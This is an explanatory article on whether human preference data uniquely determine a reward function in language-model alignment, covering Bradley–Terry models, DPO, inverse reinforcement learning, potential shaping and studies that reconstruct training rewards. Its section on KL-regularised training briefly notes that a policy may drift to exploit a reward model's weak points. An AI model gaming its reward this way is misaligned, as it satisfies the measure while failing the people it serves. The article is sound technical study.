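# Can a reward function be uniquely recovered from human preference data? Identifiability in language model alignment

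## What does it mean to infer a reward from human preferences?

A large language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers first train it to predict the next word in documents from across the internet, but a model that does this well can still give unhelpful or unsafe answers. They therefore train it further to do what people want, a stage that researchers call alignment. Much of this work uses a *reward function*, a rule that gives each response to a prompt a number for how good it is. Nobody knows how to write such a rule by hand for a request like "help me answer this email", so developers infer one from people's choices between responses and then train the language model to score well on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

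Inferring a reward from human preferences means using people's choices between responses to estimate numerical scores that would explain those choices. More than one set of scores may explain the same choices. This matters because training pushes the language model towards responses with high inferred reward, including responses that no person judged.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward is inferred from *preference data*. To produce this data, an *annotator*, a person who judges responses, sees a prompt with two or more responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator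 preferred the second answer. The record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but no reason for the choice. The annotator may have valued the correct name, the advice or the fuller reply.

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces where annotators mark on a graded scale how much better one response is, though developers often reduce these marks to a win or loss before training. Comparisons are popular mainly because they take less skill and time than writing an ideal answer. Liu and colleagues also point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer that an annotator could write down.

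Getting from wins and losses to numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of choosing one response over another depend only on their *reward gap*, the difference between their two rewards. For responses A and B to a prompt x:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

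Here r is the reward function and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The gap between A and B is 2, so an annotator picks A with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. The gap between B and C is also 2, so the annotator picks B over C with the same probability. The gap between A and C is 4, which raises the probability of picking A to about 0.98. If two responses had equal rewards, the annotator would pick each half the time.

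*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a model that economists use for consumer choice. The annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. In this model, an annotator who chooses B over A 12% of the time values A more but sometimes misperceives the rewards. In a real dataset, those choices of B could just as well come from a second annotator who prefers B.

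A *reward model* is a neural network that approximates the reward function. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the last layer, which outputs word probabilities, and attaching one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

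Suppose many annotators compare A with B and 88% choose A. A reward model with a gap of 2 incurs a loss of 0.13 each time A wins and 2.13 each time B wins, which averages to 0.365. A gap of 1 underestimates how often A wins and averages 0.433. A gap of 3 fits A's wins better but incurs a larger loss whenever B wins, and averages 0.406. The loss is lowest at the true gap. But the loss depends only on the gaps between rewards, so adding the same constant to all three rewards does not change the fit.

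### Training the language model on the reward

The next step changes the language model's *policy*, the probabilities that it assigns to responses. Simply maximising the expected reward would be risky. The reward model is an approximation, and Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift until it exploits the approximation's weak points. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the *reference model*, the language model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, multiplied by a weight β (beta). The policy that maximises expected reward minus this penalty has a closed form:

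π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The probability of a response y under the *KL-regularised policy* is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. As β increases, the reward has less influence and the policy stays closer to the reference model.

If the reference model gives A, B and C a third each and β is 1, the new probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Raising β to 2 makes them more even, at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The result also depends on the reference model. If it gives A 10%, B 30% and C 60%, the new probabilities at β = 2 are about 34%, 38% and 28%. B is then the most likely response, although A is the best and the reward is correct.

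Real prompts have far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x), and developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, receives their scores and shifts its probabilities accordingly. Z(x) does cancel when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Rearranging the closed form gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β × [log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))]

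In the example with equal thirds and β = 1, the right-hand side is log(86.7 / 11.7), which equals the gap of 2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so the reward is implicit in the policy and no separate reward model is needed.

DPO can determine the final policy less fully than the two-stage procedure does, as Zeng and colleagues illustrate with a toy case. The reference model splits its probability between two responses and gives a third zero probability. The only data are a preference for the first response over the second. The two-stage procedure produces a policy that puts all its probability on the first response. DPO's loss is just as low for policies that move part of that probability to the third response, which does not appear in the data.

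### Where developers still use learned rewards

A program can compute some rewards without human preference data, by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running tests on code. Zeng and colleagues describe a rule of this kind in a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. A fully matching answer earned 2 points, a partly mismatched one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2, with a separate point gained or lost for format. A developer who writes such a rule knows the reward exactly and doesn't need to infer it, though the rule may still miss part of what a good answer needs.

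That happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained on rule-based rewards alone. It solved problems but mixed languages in its text. For R1 itself, they added training on examples and preferences after the rule-based stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible and lists mathematics, code and retrieval among those that qualify. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, and the guide still recommends learned rewards for it despite their drawbacks. In Lambert's example, a program can check a sum of prime numbers, but an explanation of opportunity cost needs a learned reward. Lambert also says that reasoning models still go through a lot of RLHF. The question of what preference data determine has therefore narrowed to tasks where nobody can independently check the answer, which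 are also the tasks where a wrong reward is hardest to notice.

### Is this inverse reinforcement learning?

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) reverses this by looking for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether learning from comparisons counts as IRL.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the term inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) only for learning from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, and they exclude what they call pure inverse RL from their survey. They argue that demonstrations generally do not determine a reward robustly and that people do not always act as they would want a machine to act. Well-chosen questions to an annotator, they say, can avoid both problems. Sun and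 van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the term more broadly and count both RLHF and DPO as IRL methods, since each infers an underlying objective from human feedback. Lambert takes a position between these, treating IRL and RLHF as closely related but usually studied in separate fields.

The broad usage fits the mathematics better. Zeng and colleagues observe that a demonstration is a choice of one response from all possible responses, while a comparison is a choice from two. In the example, suppose a demonstrator follows the KL-regularised policy with equal reference probabilities and β = 1, and so writes A 86.7% of the time and B 11.7%. When the demonstrator writes either A or B, it is A in 86.7 / 98.4, or 88%, of cases, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The match depends on those two settings, but it is enough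 to make the long-standing doubts about IRL relevant to preference data. Kaufmann and colleagues may well be right that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, but how much more informative they are has to be proved, whichever usage we adopt.

### What unlimited data would determine

In econometrics, a quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the idea to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that the probability distribution of the observations is fully known and then asking what remains in doubt. *A general theory of identification* (2020) similarly distinguishes identification, which concerns what one can learn from data, from statistical inference, which concerns how to learn from them.

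Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B. The best-fitting reward gap is the logarithm of A's wins divided by B's wins. A wins 88 times on average, but could easily win 84 or 92 times, which would give gaps of 1.66 or 2.44 instead of the true gap of 2. This difference is called *estimation error*. It is typically about 0.3 with 100 comparisons and about 0.03 with 10,000, and it shrinks toward zero as the data grow.

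Now suppose that annotators never see C. Ten million comparisons of A with B would fix the gap between their rewards at 2 to several decimal places, but would not narrow down C's reward at all. Manski makes the general point using surveys with missing answers, where a larger sample brings in more answers but also more gaps. Only different data or a further assumption would help determine C's reward. This is a case of *partial identification*, in which unlimited data narrow the candidates to a set without singling one out. Here, the data rule out every candidate in which the rewards of A and B differ by anything other than 2.

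An inferred reward depends on assumptions as much as on data. An 88% choice rate corresponds to a reward gap of 2 only because the Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic curve relating the two. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility." A developer can always obtain a unique reward by assuming enough, but its credibility then depends on whether people choose in the assumed way.

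Two rewards are *equivalent* for a kind of data if they cannot be distinguished using that data, and equivalent for a use if they lead to the same result there. Rewards that are equivalent for one kind of data or use may not be equivalent for another. Compare the true rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with a second set of 8, 4 and 0. Training on the first set with β = 1 and on the second with β = 2 produces identical policies, because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula. Someone who examined the finished model without knowing β could not tell which set was used to train it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the two sets can be distinguished using comparisons, because annotators with the doubled rewards would choose A over B 98% of the time instead of 88%.

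How close an inferred reward must be to the true one therefore depends on how the developer uses it. Inferred rewards of 4, 3.9 and −50 would be badly wrong for these three responses. But a system that generates all three and shows the user the one with the highest reward would still pick A every time, so the error would do no harm. If the developer instead used the same wrong rewards to train a model, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the model would give response B 47.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% under the true rewards.

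## How many reward functions explain the same behaviour?

Suppose an expert always answers the example prompt with response A. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for the three responses explain this, and so do rewards of 4, 3.9 and −50. Rewards of 7, 7 and 7 also explain it, because no response is better than A. A constant reward like this makes every behaviour optimal, including always writing C, so demonstrations alone can never identify a unique reward.

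Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell faced this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the paper that formally introduced IRL. They worked out the full set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and then needed a rule for choosing one. They favoured rewards under which departing from the demonstrated behaviour would greatly reduce the total reward. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also added a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few situations. A larger penalty gives a simpler reward, but nothing in the demonstrations supports one penalty over another, so a researcher with a different idea of simplicity would infer a different reward from the same expert.

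### Moving reward around within a response

IRL research usually deals with sequences of decisions. A language model makes one decision per *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. The *state* is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the *action* is the next token, and the reward of a response is the sum of the rewards of its tokens. Many different token rewards can add up to the same totals.

Ng and Russell, with Daishi Harada, described this freedom in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and change the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

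new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. With γ = 1, each state's potential is added when the model enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. Over a whole response, all the potentials cancel except those at the start and the end. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*.

In this example, A, B and C each have two tokens, A and B share their first token, and all the reward arrives with the second token. The potential is −3 after the first token of A and B, 5 after the first token of C, and 0 at the start and the end.

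| Response | Original token rewards | Shaped token rewards | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4 | −3, 7 | 4 |
| B | 0, 2 | −3, 5 | 2 |
| C | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | 0 |

After shaping, the first token of C has a higher reward than the first token of A, although C is still the worst response and A the best. The shaped rewards are therefore a poor guide to which words people like. If the starting potential were 10 instead of 0, every response to this prompt would lose 10 points, and A would still lead B by 2.

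Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change that preserves the optimal policy in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, even with certain kinds of knowledge about where actions lead, no other additive change is guaranteed to preserve it.

The same structure appears in language models trained on expert text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the log-probability of each token equals a task reward plus a difference of potentials. For the policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, the two tokens of A have log-probabilities of −0.016 and −0.127, and those of C have −4.143 and 0. Each pair sums to the true reward minus 4.143. The log-probabilities therefore work as token rewards, but this is only one of many ways to divide credit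 between tokens, and *Beyond Imitation* has to choose a baseline to make the token rewards informative.

### Which differences matter for a given use?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to decide whether such ambiguity is harmful. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity, and a use as a function g that takes a reward function and returns a result, such as a trained policy. Each function sorts rewards into sets of equivalent ones. The data source is good enough for the use if each of its sets fits inside one of the use's sets:

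f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Suppose the data are the probabilities 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% that a policy with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities assigns to three responses. The rewards that fit are 4, 2 and 0, with any constant added to all three. These data are enough for a developer who only wants to show users the best response, because adding the constant doesn't change which response has the highest reward. Now suppose the data come from the expert who always writes A. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 fit, but so do 4, 3.9 and −50, which lead to a very different KL-regularised policy. These data are therefore not enough to train such a policy.

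Skalse and colleagues work out the sets of reward functions that explain the behaviour of several kinds of expert. For an optimal expert who takes every optimal action at least sometimes, the data determine only which actions are optimal in each state. If the expert only writes A, the data rule out the constant reward, because an expert who found all three responses equally good would sometimes write B or C. The data still don't determine how much better A is.

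A *Boltzmann-rational* expert chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, so it makes worse mistakes less often. If the observer knows how sharply the probability rises, the data determine the reward up to potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*. When chance affects which state comes next, S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average reward for each action. The same ambiguity remains for experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness.

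So a fallible expert reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. The perfect expert always writes A, while the Boltzmann-rational expert's occasional B and rarer C show how far each falls short. For whole responses, potential shaping adds the same constant to every response to a prompt, so the rates of these mistakes determine both gaps of 2. If the expert instead wrote A 90% of the time and otherwise picked at random, the mistakes would not depend on the gaps and so could not reveal them. The result therefore holds only if people err in the assumed way. Under similar assumptions, Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons also leave little ambiguity.

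They conclude that most data sources are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Whether that is enough depends on why the reward function is being learned. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a developer who only wants to imitate an expert can tolerate a wrong account of the expert's motives if it helps the imitation. The same error would defeat the purpose if the goal were to learn what a person values.

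### Using the reward somewhere else

Ambiguity in the reward function can be harmless in one environment and very harmful in another. Suppose users reply to an assistant's answer with thanks 80% of the time and a complaint 20% of the time. If the true reward is 5 for thanks and −5 for a complaint, the answer's average reward is 3. A reward of 0 for thanks and 15 for a complaint also averages 3, and an expert's behaviour would look the same under both. If the assistant moves to a setting where half the users complain, the same answer averages 0 under the true reward and 7.5 under the alternative. Rewards of about −61.7 for thanks and 261.7 for a complaint also average 3 in the original setting, but they average 100 in the new one.

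Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. For any choice of values for the actions whose consequences differ between two environments, some reward function fits the data from the first environment perfectly and gives those actions the chosen values, on average, in the second. If enough consequences differ, the data leave the reward in the second environment essentially unconstrained.

The proof requires that rewards can depend on the next state. If a reward can depend only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution disappears and the proof fails. That restriction seems reasonable for a reward that measures the quality of an answer, but not for one that measures whether the user was satisfied. The theorem also matters little within a single response, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. It matters more in conversations and when the model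 uses software tools, because a user or a program then supplies part of the next state.

Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses between going left and going right. Going left earns 1 more immediately and leads to a room worth 3 more. The log-odds of going left are 1 + 3 = 4, but an observer cannot tell how much of the 4 comes from the action and how much from the room. In a second environment, the rooms are swapped. The log-odds become 1 − 3 = −2, and the expert goes right 88% of the time. The average of 4 and −2 is 1, the immediate advantage of going left, and half their difference is 3, the extra value of the better room.

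Skalse and colleagues point to two studies that reduced ambiguity by combining behaviour across tasks. Amin and colleagues (2017) considered an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration each time it surprises the person. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that observing an expert under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Their result assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness and, as Skalse and Abate note, that rewards do not depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity left by the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. Single responses to a prompt offer less scope for this because there is no comparable environment to change.

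### Reading a reward off a trained language model

DPO inverts the formula for a KL-regularised policy to get the gap between two rewards. For a single response, the inversion reads

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the log-ratios for A, B and C are 0.96, −1.04 and −3.04. Adding 3.04 to each returns the true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, but the number 3.04 cannot be worked out from the policy.

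DPO treats β × log(π / π_ref) as the reward and leaves out the constant, which picks one member from each set of equivalent rewards. This doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but it means DPO's implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts. Suppose a second prompt has responses worth 1, −1 and −3. The gaps are the same as before, so the policy and the implicit rewards are too, although each response is 3 points worse than its counterpart. A developer who used the implicit reward of the model's best response to find prompts it handles badly would see no difference between the two prompts.

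Inversion can also recover the wrong reward, because it returns an answer even when the model is not optimal for the reward it was trained on. Whatever probabilities a model gives to responses that the reference model can also produce, some reward makes those probabilities exactly optimal. Suppose training stops early, when the model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Inversion then gives reward gaps of 1.25 between A and B and 0.69 between B and C, although both gaps were 2 in the reward that the developers used for training.

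### Attempts to reconstruct a training reward

Researchers have tested reconstruction by training a language model on a reward they know and then trying to recover that reward from the model's outputs. They usually need only samples. Take one response from the trained model and one from the reference model, shuffle them, and ask which model wrote which. If the responses are A and B, the odds that A came from the trained model are

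[π(A | x) × π_ref(B | x)] / [π(B | x) × π_ref(A | x)]

By the inversion formula, the logarithm of these odds is the reward gap divided by β. A classifier that learns to recognise the trained model's responses therefore learns the reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the open language model Llama-2-7B, which they trained on each of five existing reward models. Their network had to pick out one response by the trained model from among four by the original. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise preferences. They then trained the original model on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's outputs to the first trained model's in 46% to 49% of cases, where 50% would mean that neither was better.

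Two rewards that disagreed on about one comparison in seven thus produced very similar models. Part of the disagreement was estimation error, since increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89. More data beyond that helped little. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can produce the same policy, and say they aim to explain how training changed the model's behaviour, which does not require the exact reward.

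Recovered rewards can also classify text similarly well but differ in the size of the rewards they assign. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. The rewards they recovered classified test sentences as toxic or harmless with 84% and 88.5% accuracy. For the smaller model, they kept a candidate reward from each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these had F1 scores (which balance missed cases against false alarms) above 0.80. Some of these eight gave toxic text large negative rewards, while others gave harmless text large positive ones.

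The training loss helps explain this because it keeps falling as the gap between toxic and harmless text widens, so it places no limit on the size of the rewards. The eight candidates would be nearly interchangeable as toxicity filters but could lead to quite different models in KL-regularised training. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength, because each candidate could reflect a different human preference. This interpretation is hard to accept for this experiment, because a single classifier supplied the true reward.

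In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), from the same group at Imperial College London, then tried to narrow the set of candidate rewards. They trained four models of 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before training and one from after. Their method, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to *failures*, the pairs that the current reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally, and requires a sharper distinction between their two responses. A fresh model trained on the resulting reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for one trained on the standard IRL reward and 4% for one trained on the true reward.

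Patel and colleagues also prove that the stricter demands leave a smaller set of possible rewards. But a smaller set helps only if it still contains the true reward, and the researchers chose the extra demands rather than deriving them from the data. Requiring a gap of at least 3 between A and B, for instance, would exclude the true gap of 2. Giving failures extra weight can also distort the result. In the example, when a pair contains A and B, the trained model's response is B 12% of the time. These pairs count as failures for any reward that ranks A first. If each one counted ten times, they would outweigh the other 88% and pull the inferred gap from 2 down to zero or below. Patel and colleagues limit this effect by reducing the weight as training goes on, and they acknowledge that their method may mistake a close call for an error.

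Measurements by Patel and colleagues suggest that the risk is real. They used STARC, a distance between reward functions that ignores shifts and changes of scale. The distance from the true reward was 0.69 to 0.71 for standard IRL and 0.63 to 0.67 for failure-aware IRL when toxicity labels identified the failures. When failure-aware IRL had to find the failures itself, the distance rose to between 0.82 and 0.85, even though this version was the best at classifying text. Patel and colleagues write that this version had the lowest error, but their table shows that it had the highest.

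*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps a distribution of plausible rewards instead of choosing one. The method starts with a broad distribution and uses the Bradley–Terry model to narrow it with pairs of responses, treating the trained model's response as the preferred one. With Llama-3.2-1B, a single round of inference and five successive rounds gave almost the same accuracy, 76% and 75%, but the distribution was much narrower after five rounds. Its log-determinant, a measure of volume on a logarithmic scale, was −196 after the single round and −897 after the five.

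The spread of plausible rewards can also help detect problems in a model's outputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the spread separated affected outputs from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58 on the same task.

They also trained models on the average reward from each of the five rounds. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxicity by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", while later rewards led to fluent text. Bou and colleagues attribute the fragments to poor identification in the first round, but that round used only a fifth of the pairs, so the cause may have been ordinary estimation error. The log-determinant cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it adds up the uncertainty about every feature of the responses. It can fall sharply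 while the reward for a feature that no pair tests remains as uncertain as at the start.

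## If people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model says, what is determined?

The logistic function always rises, so each choice probability in the Bradley–Terry model comes from exactly one reward gap, and one can run the calculation backwards:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log [P(A chosen over B) / P(B chosen over A)]

The right-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing A. Suppose unlimited data show that annotators choose A over B 88.1% of the time. The odds are then 7.39 to 1, and the logarithm of 7.39 is 2, the true gap. If they choose A over C 98.2% of the time, the odds are 54.6 to 1 and the gap is 4. The choice probabilities therefore determine every response's total reward, up to one added constant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *When Your AIs Deceive You* to explain this result, which is the main positive one about preference data.

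The constant remains because only the gaps affect the choices. Rewards of 104, 102 and 100 fit exactly as well as 4, 2 and 0:

exp(104) / [exp(104) + exp(102)] = exp(4) / [exp(4) + exp(2)] = 0.88

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, proves that this holds for any constant, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. The proof also covers rankings of several responses. An annotator who ranks all three responses puts them in the order A, B, C with probability 0.76 under both sets of rewards, so longer rankings do not determine the constant either.

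A second proof in the same paper shows that the constant has no effect on the KL-regularised policy. Adding 100 to every reward multiplies both the unnormalised probability of each response and the normaliser Z(x) by exp(100/β), so the final probabilities stay the same. If annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their choices therefore provide all the reward information needed for this kind of training.

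Getting a single set of rewards requires fixing the constant by convention. Hunter works with strengths, the exponentials of the rewards, and requires them to add up to one. Another option is to set one response's reward to zero, as 4, 2 and 0 do for C, or to set the average to zero, which gives 2, 0 and −2. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) allows any weighted sum of the rewards to be set to zero, as long as the weights do not add up to zero. This rules out r(A) − r(B) = 0, whose weights are 1 and −1. That constraint would contradict the data and leave the constant free.

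### Which pairs must annotators compare?

Annotators do not have to compare every pair. If they compare A with B and B with C, the two gaps of 2 add up to a gap of 4 between A and C, even if nobody compared A with C. In the *comparison graph*, the points are responses and the links are the pairs that annotators compared. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of links joins any two responses, then unlimited data on each link determine all the gaps.

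If we add a fourth response, D, with a true reward of 1, and annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the data determine only that A is 2 points above B and D is 1 point above C. Rewards of 4, 2, 0 and 1 for A, B, C and D fit, but so do 4, 2, 10 and 11, which make D the best response. Each separate piece of the graph has its own free constant, and here the difference between the two constants greatly changes the trained model. Comparing either A or B with either C or D would determine that difference.

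A small share of the possible pairs can be enough. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 responses. Once around 0.7% of them are selected at random, or about seven partners for each response, the selected pairs are likely to connect all the responses. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that all the estimated gaps converge to the true ones as the number of responses grows, provided that the rewards stay within a bounded range and each pair's chance of selection exceeds the threshold for connecting all the responses by a further logarithmic factor. Some pairs may have a much higher chance than others.

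With limited data, a connected graph does not guarantee finite reward estimates. Suppose A wins all five of its comparisons with B. *Maximum likelihood* fits rewards by minimising the training loss. The loss per comparison is 0.127 at a reward gap of 2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

Ernst Zermelo had already used the Bradley–Terry formula in 1929, and Lester Ford proved in 1957 exactly when it has a single finite maximum-likelihood fit. For every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of every comparison, there must be a path along the arrows from every response to every other. If one group wins every comparison against the rest, no finite fit is best, because raising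 the rewards of the whole group by the same amount always improves the fit.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results. A developer planning a study can make the condition likely to hold but can't guarantee it. If annotators compare each pair of A, B and C five times, there is about a 71% chance that A never loses or C never wins, in which case no finite fit exists. With 50 comparisons per pair, that chance falls to about 0.14%.

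Preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, so the chosen response has won its only comparison and Ford's condition fails for that prompt taken alone. A reward model can still produce moderate scores because one network scores every prompt and response. For the same reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states that existing theorems about fitting neural networks to yes-or-no data do not apply directly to reward models.

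### Why the DPO loss can have several minimisers

DPO fits the policy to the comparisons using the same Bradley–Terry loss, so gaps in the comparison graph leave the policy itself partly undetermined. Suppose annotators compare A with B without limit but never see C. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the loss is lowest whenever the model is 7.39 times as likely to write A as B, regardless of how often it writes C.

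| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 44.0% | 6.0% | 50.0% | 2 |
| 8.8% | 1.2% | 90.0% | 2 |

All three policies minimise the DPO loss, although only the first is optimal for the true rewards. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that the solution is unique if every possible response has a positive probability of being sampled. Otherwise, some solutions make the sampled responses arbitrarily improbable. In the last row of the table, for example, the policy gives almost no probability to either of the responses that annotators judged.

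This situation is normal for language models. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, observe that a prompt has infinitely many possible responses, and prove that the minimiser is not unique if even one of them never appears in the data. They also list disconnected graphs and datasets in which every other response always loses to the same winner as causes of non-uniqueness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second is a problem of limited data, because a winner with a finite reward would eventually lose. But the reward of a response that never appears stays undetermined however much data developers collect on the others.

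Training a separate reward model does not remove the ambiguity, because the reward it assigns to C depends on how it generalises from other text. If that reward is too high, reinforcement learning will push the language model towards C.

Hong and colleagues measured the implicit rewards that a DPO-trained model assigns to answers written for other prompts, which are almost certainly bad responses. These rewards should be far below those of rejected answers written for the right prompt, but they were not substantially lower. Their proposed method, Energy Preference Alignment, adds such mismatched answers to the loss as extra losing responses, and it outperformed DPO on public benchmarks.

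They also prove that their underlying model always has a unique best fit. The proof applies to a richer kind of data, the probability that people prefer a given response to all other possible responses at once. No annotator can supply this, so the practical method approximates it with the chosen response and a sample of losing ones. The added information comes from assuming that mismatched answers are bad, which is reasonable but does little to rank plausible answers that nobody compared.

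### Comparing parts of responses

Potential shaping changes the rewards of individual tokens but not the totals, so comparisons can reveal it only if they are between fragments rather than full responses. In the earlier example, shaping changed the rewards of the first tokens of A and C from 0 to −3 and 5, respectively. An annotator who compared only these two tokens would choose each half the time under the original rewards, but choose A's about 0.03% of the time under the shaped ones.

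Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible step exactly. They fix even the constant, because they include the empty fragment, whose reward is zero by definition. An annotator would choose A's first token over the empty fragment 50% of the time under the original rewards and 5% of the time under the shaped ones.

For whole sequences, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker result. Noisy comparisons determine the reward up to potential shaping in which every starting state has the same potential, and they don't constrain the reward for steps that can never occur. In a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so this leaves one added constant shared by all prompts. Their result assumes that annotators also compare sequences with different starting states. Preference data for language models normally compare responses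 to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant for each prompt.

The result for fragments is hard to use in practice. An annotator can hardly say whether the word "The" is better than no text at all. People may judge a longer fragment, such as a promising opening paragraph, by the answer it seems likely to lead to. Their choices would then reflect expected future reward as well as the fragment's own reward, and the theorem would no longer apply.

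### What annotators' mistakes reveal

How often annotators make mistakes in comparisons reveals the size of the gaps between rewards, just as an expert's mistakes do in demonstrations. An annotator who never errs makes the same choices whether responses A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 or 4, 3.9 and −50. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model would choose A over B 88% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second.

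Skalse and colleagues express this by comparing the sets of rewards that fit each kind of data. Noiseless comparisons of fragments never determine the reward's overall scale. In some environments, they also allow any change to the rewards of individual steps that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Noisy comparisons of the same fragments remove both ambiguities, so they are strictly more informative.

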